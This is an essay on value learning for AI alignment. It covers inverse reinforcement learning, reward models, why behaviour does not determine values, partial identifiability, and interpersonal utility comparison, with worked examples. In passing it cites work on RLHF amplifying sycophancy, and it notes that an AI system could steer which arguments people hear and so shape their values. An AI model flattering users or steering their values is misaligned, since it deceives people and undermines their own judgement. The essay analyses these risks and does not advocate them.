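# Value learning without a ground truth for human values: fixing values by convention or by happiness

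## What it means for human values to have no ground truth

Value learning tries to get an AI system to infer what people value from data about them, instead of having programmers write those values down. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue aims that people would endorse. Writing values down looks hopeless to many researchers. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, points out that philosophers cannot agree on how to restate a word like "happiness" in other abstract words, let alone in terms a computer could execute. Nobody could write out how to beat a professional at Go either, so engineers built programs that learned how, and value learning takes the same approach to values.

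A Go program can measure its errors against the result of a game, because the rules settle who won. A ground truth is a fact like this, independent of the learning process, against which someone could check what the system learned. People who doubt that human values have a ground truth often mean different things. Some mean only that values are hard to observe. Some philosophers go much further and hold that there is no fact about how one person's gain compares with another's loss, which is part of what the system would need to know. *The Pursuit of Happiness* (Narens and Skyrms, 2020) offers two ways to proceed if the stronger claim is true. People can settle the comparison by convention, or they can measure each person's happiness on a scale that lets them combine the measurements without comparing one person's happiness with another's.

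### How a machine can learn values

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a goal that would explain someone's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and the system learns by trial and error to behave in a way that collects a high total. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines the inverse problem as extracting the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives driving as an example. A good driver trades speed against safety and comfort but would struggle to say how much weight each gets. A system can watch the driver, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the road, and look for the weights that explain the driving.

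A reward model learns from choices between examples. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person compares two short clips of a system's behaviour and says which is better. The learning program looks for a reward function that gives the preferred clip a higher total reward. The resulting model then scores new behaviour in the person's place while the system trains. The same method works for text. If someone reads two draft replies to a medical question and prefers the one that admits doubt, the reward model learns to score such replies higher.

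The same paper separates two ways of judging the outcome. Sometimes the experimenters already know a reward function that generates the person's preferences, so they can use it as a ground truth and compute how well the system did. Otherwise they can only look at the behaviour and judge how well it satisfies the person. The paper notes that this second situation is where the method would be useful in practice.

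Theorists usually describe the goal itself as a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person prefers the option with the higher expected utility, the average of its possible numbers weighted by their probabilities. In an example from Bykvist and Gustafsson's (2023) review of *The Pursuit of Happiness*, one option brings 9 or 1 with equal chance, and the other brings 6 for certain. The gamble has an expected utility of 9 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 5, so the person takes the sure 6. If every number is doubled and increased by ten, the gamble comes to 20 and the sure thing to 22, so the person still takes the sure thing. A person's choices among gambles therefore leave the scale's zero and unit arbitrary, which makes it an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius.

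*What is ambitious value learning?*, a post in an online series on the subject, describes the most extreme form of value learning. The proposal is to learn from human behaviour one explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, and have an AI system maximise its expected value. A system that had learned a driver's goals could drive better than the driver, while one that only imitates the driver can at best match them. The approach depends heavily on getting the function right, since even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results. It also assumes that a correct function exists.

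### Four claims in one phrase

In its mildest sense, "no ground truth" means that values are hidden. Petersen retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine has the goal of realising the values that someone has described in an envelope, but has not read the description. It might give 3 per cent confidence to one utility function and 17 per cent to another, act for now on the weighted average of all its candidates, and adjust the weights as it learns more about the writer. Its guesses can be better or worse because the envelope contains a description. An empty envelope would look the same from outside, so the hiddenness of values is no reason to think that there is no fact about them. That claim needs a separate argument.

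A different complaint is that the evidence fits several accounts of what a person values. A driver who keeps well back from the car ahead may fear a crash or want to spare the brakes, and a recording of the journey fits both explanations. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts by characterising the whole set of reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal, and later proofs show that the ambiguity is hard to remove. But there may be a fact about what the driver values, and further evidence, such as the driver's own answer, could reveal it.

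If all possible evidence fit several accounts of a person's values equally well, it would be more tempting to conclude that no fact makes one of them right. *What is ambitious value learning?* allows the learner unlimited computing power and even lets it place people in simulated worlds with fake memories. A commenter on the post replied that a person's actions alone are compatible with many goals, and that looking inside the brain leaves open how to interpret what is there. Someone who thinks values consist only in behaviour and its causes in the brain may conclude that there is no further fact, while someone who thinks they consist in more than that will say that the fact exists but the learner cannot discover it. Data cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides accept all the same data.

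Values also shift with context and time. Joel Saarinen bases his argument on this in the February 2024 forum post that brought the conventions idea into AI alignment. He notes that we might usually think it fine to leave a party early, but that you should probably stay if it is your sister's bachelorette party. He concludes that no pairing of situations with values, and no utility function inferred from behaviour, will hold in every case, because some further detail might always call for a different value.

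The party example supports a weaker conclusion than Saarinen draws from it. A utility function can take account of whose party it is, and the functions in *What is ambitious value learning?* may depend on the whole history of events. A target with many exceptions is hard to write down and learn, but it still exists. Saarinen himself believes there is a right way to behave in a given situation, though he denies that one unchanging set of values yields it every time. On his view, a learner still has many facts to get right about how to behave in particular situations.

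Changes in a person's values over time pose a more serious problem. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?* a commenter objected that people who live through different experiences end up with different values, so no collection of simulated lives could reveal one consistent utility function. The post's author suggested starting from the person as they are today. But he conceded that anyone who thinks different experiences would make someone a different person, with different values, has a very good reason to think the search for the true human utility function is doomed. He also broadly agreed that someone may settle on different goals for life depending on which convincing moral arguments they hear. If so, the values the learner is looking for depend on which arguments a person happens to encounter, and an AI system could influence which ones those are.

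The last and strongest claim is that some question about values has no answer, known or unknown. Henri Poincaré took a similar view of geometry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), he held that there is no fact of the matter about the geometry of physical space, and that choosing axioms is like choosing the metric system. He thought experiments guide the choice but don't make it true. Narens and Skyrms develop a view of this type about interpersonal comparison, the judgement that an outcome matters more to one person than another outcome does to someone else.

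This is a problem for a value learner because, on Petersen's account, learning means adjusting something in response to error, and error presupposes a standard. The chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen above its knights because queens help to win games, and it would give up the queen for a win. It never learned to value winning, which was the standard it started with. A system with no standard for comparing two people's gains could still change its estimates, but no change would count as a correction.

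Bykvist and Gustafsson argue that some such comparisons are plainly true, even though it may not be easy to know which. They complain that the book gives no argument for so radical a conventionalism about well-being. Their position shows that one can accept the mildest claim, that other minds are hard to read, and still reject the strongest, that there is nothing in them to compare.

### Conventions and norms

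A convention is a stable pattern of agreement that could have been different and that people keep because others keep it. The standard example is driving on the right in the United States. Driving on the left would work just as well, but no driver has a reason to switch alone. The philosopher David Lewis developed the modern form of the idea in *Convention* (1969), using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) restates his central game. Two players each pick A or B, and each receives 1 if the picks match and 0 if they differ. Both picking A and both picking B are stable outcomes, and the payoffs favour neither.

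Lewis defines a convention as a pattern of behavior that meets several conditions in a group repeatedly facing the same kind of situation. Everyone conforms to the pattern and expects the others to. They have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions, and each wants everyone to conform provided that nearly everyone does. Each would also have wanted everyone to follow some rival pattern if nearly everyone had followed that one, and this condition is what makes a convention arbitrary. All of this is common knowledge: everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

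Choosing which side of the road to drive on is easy because hardly anyone cares which side it is. Conventions are harder to settle when someone has to give way. The *Convention* entry describes a game in which two people want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. If they meet, the one whose favourite it is gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they miss each other, both get 0. Either restaurant could become the convention, and either would favour one of them. If they both follow a single coin toss, each averages 1.5. Skyrms, who co-wrote *The Pursuit of Happiness*, has argued that conventions in general should be treated as arrangements that tie people's actions to a shared signal, as drivers at a crossing follow the traffic light. An agreement about whose gain counts for more looks much closer to the restaurant game than to the side of the road, since the parties have something to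 lose by it.

Conventions can also create facts. Money has value because people treat it as valuable, yet anyone who denies that a valid banknote will buy bread is wrong. Even if no fact settles how to compare two people before they reach an agreement, there is a fact afterwards about what they agreed, and an AI system could learn it or get it wrong. Bykvist and Gustafsson read Narens and Skyrms as holding that the comparison itself still cannot be true, and that people mistake it for a truth because it helps them choose among several stable arrangements.

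A norm is a shared expectation about what to do in a kind of situation, backed by approval or disapproval. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, finds this core of collective approval and sanction in every field that studies norms. She adds that people follow social norms on condition that others do. She distinguishes these from moral norms by whether other people's noncompliance is a reasonable excuse, as it is for not paying dues but not for murder. A convention in Lewis's sense needs no disapproval to keep it going. Drivers, for example, have enough reason to stay on their side of the road because they would otherwise risk hitting oncoming traffic.

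Conventions and norms overlap in practice. Lewis expected conventions to turn into norms, since people who rely on one another to conform will reproach those who don't. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that his account ties a convention too closely to what people actually do. Her example, which counts as a norm in the terms used here, was a circle of friends in which one ought to send a thank-you note after dinner although few still do.

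The gap between expectation and behaviour is a practical problem for a machine that learns by watching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites a study of the Ik, hunter-gatherers who, when starving, hunted alone so that nobody could oblige them to share the catch. An observer who recorded only their actions would have seen no sharing, and might have missed that the duty to share was shaping how they hunted.

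### Where the two approaches come from

Narens and Skyrms were trying to repair utilitarianism rather than align AI. Classical utilitarianism tells a society to maximise the sum of its members' happiness, but that sum means little if their happiness can't be measured in a common unit. According to Bykvist and Gustafsson, the book traces attempts to measure happiness from Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, to the twentieth-century economist John Harsanyi, then turns to modern measurement theory and psychophysics, the study of how sensations vary with their causes. Narens and Skyrms conclude that none of these approaches provides a satisfactory way to compare happiness between people, and they suggest two ways forward.

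One option is to keep comparing people's happiness, but to treat the comparisons as wholly or partly conventional and study how such conventions form. The other is to stop comparing people and multiply their happiness instead of adding it. This requires measuring each person's happiness on a ratio scale, which, like length, has a real zero and an arbitrary unit. If Alice's figures all double, every product doubles too, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same.

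Saarinen takes up only the first of these two proposals. He calls it the "Pursuit of Happiness / Conventions" approach, which combines the book's title with the name of one proposal and can easily be mistaken for the name of both. He compares it with procedures by two other thinkers and ranks them by their promise for AI. He also supplies the connection to alignment. People often reach acceptable outcomes where, on this view, no correct answer existed beforehand. He suggests that, to the extent we trust the process they use, we might want an AI system to aim at the outcome that process would reach.

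Saarinen worries about human values in general and how they vary from one party to the next. Narens and Skyrms make a narrower claim, that no fact settles the rate of exchange between one person's utility and another's. Their model of how a convention forms assumes that each person already has a utility function. The multiplication proposal likewise relies on a measurement of each person's happiness, so neither proposal explains how an AI system could find out what a single person values.

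## Why observed behaviour does not determine what a person values

A system that tries to learn one person's values from their behaviour has to work out both what the person wants and how well they pursue it, because behaviour depends on both. Someone who misses a train may have been in no hurry to leave, or may have misread the timetable. The system can't identify the person's goal without an estimate of their competence, and it has to make that estimate from the same behaviour.

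Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this precise. In their terms, a policy describes what a person would do in every situation. A planner is whatever turns the person's reward function into that policy, including all their good sense, biases and blunders. A planner p and a reward function R together explain the person if applying p to R yields the policy they actually follow.

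Suppose that Ann takes the soup whenever her canteen offers soup and sandwiches. Perhaps soup is worth 1 to her, a sandwich is worth 0, and her planner always picks whatever is worth most. Or perhaps soup is worth −1, a sandwich is still worth 0, and her planner always picks whatever is worth least. Or perhaps everything is worth 0 to her, and she takes soup from a fixed habit unrelated to rewards. All three explanations predict soup every day, but they imply different actions for an AI system built to help her. It should bring her soup if she is rational, a sandwich if she always picks what she values least, and nothing in particular if she has no goal.

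If a planner p and a reward R explain someone's behaviour, then so do the opposite reward and a planner that treats every reward as p would treat its negative, because the two reversals cancel out. Any reward function fits any policy, since a planner can ignore the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a system does without further assumptions, some reward function that fits the behaviour would leave it short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

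More observation would not help, because the system in the argument already knows the person's policy perfectly and can predict everything they would do. Other kinds of ambiguity are easier to reduce. For example, we could watch how the driver who keeps her distance behaves in a hire car, where she doesn't pay for the brakes. If she still keeps back, she is probably afraid of a crash. But we can conclude this only if we assume that she drives sensibly given her aims, and the system doesn't know whether she does.

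### Why simplicity does not help

The natural response is to dismiss the odd explanations of Ann's lunch as silly and have the system prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many theories fit their data. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Applying the planner to the reward in any explanation of Ann's behaviour reproduces her policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. But it takes only a few more lines to turn that program into a bad explanation. One can pair a reward that is always zero with a planner that runs the policy, or give a reward of 1 to whatever Ann does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the action with the biggest immediate reward. These bad explanations are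 therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

A sensible account of Ann is probably longer, because it has to state where she goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An account of what those people really thought the goods were worth would have to state how far the digits distorted each price, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people disagree about what counts as irrational, so a list of someone's mistakes contains information that isn't in the policy.

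This last step is a conjecture, supported by arguments rather than a proof. The other results also depend on the choice of programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single character. They require a language in which operations like reversing a sign are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Even if the conjecture is false and the sensible explanation is the shortest, its exact opposite is only a couple of minus signs longer, so a preference for simplicity would give a system very little reason to think that Ann likes soup rather than hates it.

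### The noisy-choice model

In practice, researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming a planner. Saarinen wrote in a post that inverse reinforcement learning treats behaviour as a perfect display of people's values. Charlie Steiner replied that the method typically includes a model of human error, although he thought the usual model was simplistic.

The usual one is the noisy-choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value), where the value includes the action's later consequences and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best. With two options, the probability of choosing the better one is

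1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)),

where the gap is the difference between their values.

If β is 2 and the gap is 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 88 per cent. If β is 1 and the gap is 2, the probability is the same. Only the product of β and the gap affects the choices, so an observer can't tell from them whether someone is following a mild preference consistently or a strong one erratically. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a person whose randomness differs from what the learner assumes looks the same as a person with a rescaled reward.

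For one person with a constant β, this is mostly harmless. Ann's choices can still show that she prefers soup to a sandwich twice as strongly as she prefers a sandwich to a salad. They leave only the unit of her utility scale open, and that unit is arbitrary anyway, though it matters when she has to be compared with a second person. But suppose Ann has a β of 2 in the morning, when she is alert, and a β of 1 in the evening, when she is tired. She picks tea over coffee on 88 per cent of mornings and a film over a book on 88 per cent of evenings. A system that assumes a constant β will conclude that the two preferences are equally strong, when the evening preference is twice as strong.

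The model also has the odd consequence that mistakes are informative. Someone who never errs will take the soup every time, whether they like it slightly more or much more. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour reveal more about the reward than error-free comparisons do. With unlimited noisy data and a known β, a learner could recover the whole reward function, except for events that can't happen. They warn that this relies very heavily on the exact form of the noise. The learner uses the assumed noise formula to infer the strength of preferences from error rates.

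Reward models usually use the same formula with the amount of noise fixed in advance. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a more flexible kind that gives each reply an average score and a spread around it. They show that multiplying every average score and spread by the same positive number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the scale.

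Their remedy is to label each reply according to whether it passes a low and a high threshold of quality. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. A reply that passes the low one 98 per cent of the time and the high one half the time has an average score of 1 and a spread of about 0.5. If it passed the low one only 84 per cent of the time, the average would still be 1 but the spread would be about 1. The labels therefore make it possible to tell the average from the spread. In the experiments, however, the labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the scale depends on an outside standard that somebody chose to trust.

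### What can change without changing the data

Even a learner that knows exactly how people choose and has unlimited data may only be able to narrow the reward function down to a set of possibilities. Researchers call this partial identifiability. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of data unchanged.

One kind of change moves reward between the possible results of a single action without changing the average. For example, suppose a commuter's bus passes a lake half the time and a market half the time. A ride is worth 5 to her on average whether the lake is worth 10 and the market nothing, or the reverse. She will take the bus equally often either way, so her behaviour can't show which view she enjoys.

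The other kind, potential shaping, adds rewards that cancel out over time. It assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor, the share of its value a reward keeps when delayed by one step. If γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 for a café and 0 everywhere else, entering the café adds 9 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 10. A person who leaves one step after entering discounts that loss to 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the total value of the visit doesn't change. For someone who follows the noisy-choice model with a known β, these two kinds of change and their combinations are the only changes to the reward that leave the policy unchanged.

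Ambiguity is harmless when every reward function left in the set would lead to the same decision. Neither of these changes affects how policies rank in the environment where the system learned, so the system can use any reward function in the set there. Data from someone who always acts optimally is less useful because it identifies the best policies but usually doesn't determine how the others rank, which matters if the system can't find the best policy and has to settle for a good one.

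This ambiguity matters when conditions change. If the commuter moves to a town where the bus always passes the lake, a ride is worth 10 on one reading of her behaviour and nothing on the other. Skalse and colleagues show that wherever the new environment has different odds from the old one, a reward that fits the data perfectly could assign any average value to an action. This result assumes that rewards can depend on what happens next, and data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. But it is a serious problem for ambitious value learning, which aims to act well in situations that nobody has been in.

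### When people do not choose as the model assumes

The results on partial identifiability assume that the learner has the right model of choice, which it won't have for real people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how wrong the model can be before the conclusions fail. The assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no error. The noisy-choice model tolerates some. If the aim is only to find the best policy, it works for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, whatever their mistakes look like. If the aim is to rank all policies correctly, the only error it tolerates is a wrong β.

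So the model can handle slips but has trouble with habitual mistakes. For example, a smoker may usually light up even though, by their own standards, they would be better off not doing so. This case fails even the weaker condition, and the learner will infer that the smoker wants the cigarette.

Skalse and Abate also find that a tiny error about how people discount the future can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. In the café example, if γ is really 0.8, the person counts the loss from leaving as 8 rather than 9, so each visit gains 1. With a Φ of 10,000 it would gain 1,000, and nothing in the data limits the size of Φ. Small errors about how actions lead to outcomes can distort the inferred reward just as much.

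These worst-case results show that a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, but not how often the inference goes badly wrong. Skalse and Abate report that a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues found large errors when the model of human choice was wrong, and smaller ones when it was more accurate. This is some reason to think better models are worth having even if none is perfect.

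A good fit to the data may not show that the model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a close variant of the noisy-choice model can explain any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen. Some reward will therefore always fit, but it need not be the person's own.

Comparisons give the model more chances to fail, because the same option appears in several pairs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four replies, a, b, c and d. People prefer b to d 98 per cent of the time, d to c 94 per cent and c to b 64 per cent. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, but the learning procedure will still return the scores that fit best. The preferences, measured directly, lean on average towards a and b, but the fitted scores put c and d ahead.

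People are also still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone whose choices improve with experience, and shows that in general their behaviour reveals only which action they prefer in each situation, not how the other actions compare. More can be inferred by assuming that the person chooses noisily, making mistakes at rates set by a formula. But this is a strange assumption to make about someone with limited knowledge because, as the paper points out, they would have to know the value of every option perfectly to make mistakes at exactly those rates.

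### Do better assumptions solve the problem?

One reply is that researchers can infer values from more than behaviour and a preference for short programs. We know a lot about the mistakes people make, and some researchers have built this knowledge into their models. Skalse and Abate describe work on people who discount the future inconsistently and on people who are risk-averse. Another group tried to learn the pattern of errors from data, but ran into significant practical difficulties.

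Asking people what they want is useful, but in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework speech is just more behaviour, so a system still has to assume that it is a better guide than other behaviour. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one commenter proposed learning first from how people say they want their lives to go. The reply was that this assumes people can be mistaken about everything except how they want their lives to go. The commenter agreed that the assumption was false, since he was almost certainly mistaken about this himself.

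Looking inside the person might help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may be calling because she wants his money and judges from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and judges from his confident manner that he has the better hand. If Alice were a short computer program, we could read the code to tell which explanation was right, provided that variables with names like "cards" stand for what their names suggest. We can't read a brain this way because nobody has labelled its variables.

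Language models are probably the most promising source of assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Human writing is full of these judgements, and a language model trained on it can learn them. If asked about Ann, it would very likely answer that she likes soup.

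I think this makes the silly explanations much less of a practical worry, but it moves the problem into the assumptions. The writing is evidence of what people assume about each other, but designers who build a system that relies on those assumptions also treat them as correct. This does no harm in the case of Ann's lunch, because nobody seriously believes that she is trying to eat badly.

This problem matters more where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another study in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Suppose a smoker says they want to quit but never does. We could believe them and treat the smoking as a mistake, or we could take the smoking to show what they want and treat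 their words as something people feel they ought to say. Both accounts can fit everything the smoker ever says and does. A language model's answer may favour one account, but it will reflect the judgements of the people who wrote its training text, who may have been just as divided.

One account of the smoker can be the correct one only if there is a right way to separate values from mistakes. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, its author assumed that a best model of human mistakes exists in principle. A commenter found this obscure, and expected that we would always worry about getting our values wrong by a standard we can't properly describe. The author also suggested that a wrong model might still lead to a utility function close enough to the true one for things to go very well. That may be so, but it would be risky to count on it, given how far a small error can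 spread in Skalse and Abate's results.

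## Why one person's gain cannot simply be measured against another's loss

Ann's choices between soup and sandwiches do not fix the unit of her utility scale, which does not matter if a system has only Ann to please. But suppose the canteen can make only one hot dish, and Ann wants soup while Bob wants stew. Even a system that knew both people's preferences perfectly would have to judge who would be more disappointed, and it could not infer that from their choices.

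### Interval scales and ratio scales

We convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, so 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The ratio between the two temperatures changes with the scale, so we can't call the second twice as hot as the first. But a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice as big as a rise from 10 to 15 on either scale, because in Fahrenheit the two rises are 18 and 9 degrees. An interval scale like this lets us compare differences, but not say how many times bigger one value is than another. Length has a true zero, so it has a ratio scale, which lets us do both. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank whether we measure them in metres or feet.

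We can convert Celsius into Fahrenheit because we can put both thermometers in the same water. If two thermometers were sealed in separate rooms, each with its own numbering, we could tell which changes within each room were larger, but not whether a rise of 5 on one was bigger than a rise of 3 on the other.

The standard way to measure utility gives each person a separate scale, which can't be compared with anyone else's. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed this method, which derives a person's utilities from their preferences among gambles. Narens and Skyrms (2018), in *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others*, illustrate this limit with a couple called Adam and Eve. Adam offers to wash the dishes, which Eve would otherwise do, because he thinks he would mind less than she would.

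Suppose Adam and Eve each like eating out best, because it leaves no dishes, and washing up least, and that these outcomes have utilities of 10 and 0 for each of them. If Eve thinks an evening when Adam washes up is as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of eating out and a 40 per cent chance of washing up herself, its utility for her is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Adam thinks an evening when Eve washes up is only as good as a 30 per cent chance of eating out and a 70 per cent chance of washing up himself, so its utility for him is 3. Washing up, rather than having the other person do it, lowers Eve's utility by 6 and Adam's by 3, so Adam should do it if the aim is the highest total utility.

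But Eve's preferences didn't require us to give her best outcome 10. If we give it 4, an evening when Adam washes up gets 2.4, and she still ranks every gamble as she did before. Eve now loses 2.4 by washing up and Adam loses 3, so Eve should do it. Where we set her zero makes no difference, because adding 100 to all her utilities adds 100 to both totals. Narens and Skyrms point out that knowing each other's preferences perfectly wouldn't help Adam and Eve, because those preferences don't determine the unit.

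One remedy is to give everyone's best outcome the same number and everyone's worst outcome the same number, as the first calculation did. Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, mentions this 0-to-1 rule as one of several controversial additions to the theory. But the result depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose the drains might block and Eve would have to clear them, which she would hate far more than washing up. If clearing the drains gets 0 and eating out stays at 10, washing up might rise to 6 and an evening when Adam washes up to 8.4. Washing up now lowers Eve's score by only 2.4, so under the rule she should do it, even though nobody's feelings about the dishes have changed.

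### Jevons and Robbins on other minds

The economist William Stanley Jevons described the problem in 1871, long before von Neumann and Morgenstern. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, in a passage that *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability of Utility* (Narens and Luce, 1983) quotes at length. If the first mind were more susceptible to everything in the same proportion, we could never find out. In the example, Eve's loss would be 6,000 instead of 6, but she would make all the same choices.

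Jevons also thought that economists had no need to compare minds, because each person acts by weighing their own motives. Robbins (1932) developed this point in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. To explain why someone buys a loaf for sixpence, an economist only has to know that the buyer prefers the loaf to whatever else sixpence would buy and that the baker prefers the sixpence to the loaf, not which of them gets more satisfaction from the sale. This is a good defence of a science that explains prices, but it doesn't help a government or an AI system that has to choose between helping one person and helping another.

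Robbins used the argument against a popular case for redistribution. Many economists reasoned that because people value extra money less as they get richer, a pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. They concluded that moving money from rich to poor would raise total satisfaction as long as it did not reduce production. Robbins accepted the premise but objected that it describes one person at different levels of income, so it cannot show how two people compare.

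Robbins argued that nobody could test a comparison of one person's satisfaction with another's. If we disagree about whether someone prefers one thing to another, we can ask them or watch what they choose. But suppose A has £1,000 a year, B has £2,000, and each insists that he gets more satisfaction from his last pound than the other does. Neither can look into the other's mind, and a blood test would not measure satisfaction. Robbins imagined a visitor who claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. We might find the claim hateful, he said, but we could not show that it was wrong. We also could not show that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, which he thought democracies assume because it is convenient.

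Robbins called such comparisons "conventional", but his argument is mainly about evidence. He wrote that the assumptions behind the case for redistribution could never be verified "whether they are true or false", so they may still be one or the other. He also accepted that people could defend redistribution on moral grounds, as long as they did not claim that science had proved them right.

### Preferences about being someone else

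The economist John Harsanyi used von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to put two people's utilities on one scale. He supposed that people have extended preferences, which cover both what happens and who they are when it happens. Adam can then compare washing up as himself with washing up as Eve. If he also has consistent preferences among gambles over these outcomes, von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives him one utility scale for all of them.

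For example, Adam might consider two gambles. The first gives him an equal chance of being Adam and washing up or being Eve and not washing up. The second gives him an equal chance of being Adam and not washing up or being Eve and washing up. If he prefers the first, then on his scale Eve loses more by washing up than he does.

Narens and Skyrms turn such preferences into a tradeoff constant, the factor that converts Eve's utility units into Adam's, as one of them sees it. If u is Adam's scale for the extended outcomes, his constant is

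[u(best for Eve) − u(worst for Eve)] / [u(best for Adam) − u(worst for Adam)].

Suppose Adam rates eating out as Eve at 12 and washing up as Eve at 2, and rates the same outcomes as himself at 10 and 0. His constant is (12 − 2) / (10 − 0) = 1. If he doubled all these numbers or added 50 to them, the constant would still be 1, because it is a ratio of differences. So each person has a definite view of the exchange rate even though their scale is arbitrary.

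But Eve also has extended preferences, and hers may give a different constant. Suppose that on her scale the step from washing up to eating out is worth 4 for herself and 10 for Adam, so her constant is 0.4. We again measure each person's ordinary utilities from 0 to 10. Adam counts Eve's loss from doing the dishes as 6 × 1 = 6, which is more than his own loss of 3, so he thinks he should do them. Eve counts her loss as 6 × 0.4 = 2.4, which is less than Adam's 3, so she thinks she should do them. If they had each other's constants, each would think the other should do the dishes.

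Harsanyi's answer was that people are alike at some ultimate level of description, and would agree about tradeoffs at that level. Narens and Skyrms say he postulates this, and they consider it debatable. The method also relies on Adam imagining Eve's life accurately. Schulz notes that imagining ourselves in other people's position works only if we are similar enough to them. Otherwise, when Adam imagines Eve washing up, he would be working out how he would feel about it rather than how she would.

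### Why agreement is not enough

People compare each other's gains and losses all the time, and the economist I. M. D. Little thought it absurd to call this a delusion. When we call a man habitually miserable, we mean that he is more miserable than most people, since he can't usually be more miserable than he usually is. Little argued that if we know such a man well and his friends all agree with us, it would be nonsense to suggest that he might secretly be the happiest of men.

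Narens and Luce agree that people seem to compare one person's gain with another's loss successfully. They suspect we believe in these comparisons mainly because people who live closely together come to agree about who cares more. They show that two people can agree about everything without having discovered how their utilities really compare.

In their model, Adam has his own utility function and a guess about Eve's. He says that outcome A matters more to him than outcome B matters to Eve if his utility for A is higher than his guess of her utility for B. Eve makes the same comparison using her own utilities and a guess about his. Suppose A is worth 7 to Adam and B is worth 3 to Eve, each on their own scale. If Adam doubles Eve's numbers to guess her utilities and Eve halves his numbers to guess his, he compares 7 with 6, she compares 3.5 with 3, and both say that A matters more to Adam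 than B does to Eve. If he triples her numbers and she divides his by three, he compares 7 with 9, she compares about 2.3 with 3, and both say that B matters more to Eve than A does to Adam.

Adam and Eve would agree about every other pair of outcomes too. Narens and Luce prove that this happens with any increasing rule, even one that stretches some parts of the scale more than others, as long as the other person applies the rule in reverse. If Adam applies the rule g to Eve's utilities, his utility is at least g(hers) exactly when applying g in reverse to his utility gives at least hers, which is the comparison Eve makes. Two people can therefore agree completely under infinitely many ways of comparing their utilities.

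Asking about joint benefit might help, so Narens and Luce suppose that Adam and Eve also compare packages that give something to both of them. Each person adds up the two utilities as they see them. Suppose that, on their own scales, the first package gives Adam 9 and Eve 0, while the second gives Adam 4 and Eve 2.

| Adam's rule for Eve's utilities | Adam's totals for the two packages | Eve's totals for the two packages | Result |
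|---|---|---|---|
| Double them | 9 and 8 | 4.5 and 4 | Both choose the first |
| Triple them | 9 and 10 | 3 and about 3.3 | Both choose the second |
| Square them | 9 and 8 | 3 and 4 | They disagree |

Squaring fails because it makes a unit near the top of Eve's scale count for more than a unit near the bottom. Narens and Luce prove that if two people add utilities and agree about joint benefit as well as about single outcomes, the rule must be linear, meaning it can multiply by any positive number and may add a constant. Adam and Eve would agree perfectly whether he doubled or tripled her utilities, but doubling and tripling would lead to different choices of package.

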